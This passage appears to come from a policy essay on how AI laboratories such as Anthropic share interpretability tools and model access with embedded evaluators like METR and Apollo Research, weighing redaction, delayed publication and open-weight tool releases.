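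Anthropic's exceptions also matter more for interpretability research than for other work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists certain details of model architecture among the things the company may black out. Although a report on whether staff followed a safety rule loses little without those details, a report on a circuit might be hard to interpret, and its result harder to repeat on another model.

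Embedded evaluators can't replace the outside field in developing tools. Apollo Research's six people for four months amount to two person-years of work on a short list of questions. They leave behind reports, but no dictionaries, code or trained students. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

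### Delayed publication and artifacts for open models

Delay harms outsiders less than permanent secrecy and protects most of what companies care about. Anthropic published natural language autoencoders about three months after it released Opus 4.6, which it had used them to audit. That delay is shorter than the estimated gap between the best closed and open models, so outsiders had the method by about the time they might expect to have models of similar strength. A two-year delay would be more harmful, because the company might have retired the model by then and people would have relied on its safety claims in the meantime. Delay works particularly well for detectors, since a laboratory can publish a probe once it has a better one.

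Anthropic usually releases tools only for open-weight models. This gives outsiders most of what they need to test and improve a method, and reveals almost nothing about the closed model's design. Outsiders still can't check claims about Claude, but embedded evaluators could. If a laboratory released such tools and also hosted embedded evaluators, the remaining loss would be fairly small, mainly the variety of experiments that thousands of people might have tried on its model. But the tools are only as useful as the open models they work on. If the best models outsiders could download were several years behind the frontier, even generously shared tools would help them study the wrong models.
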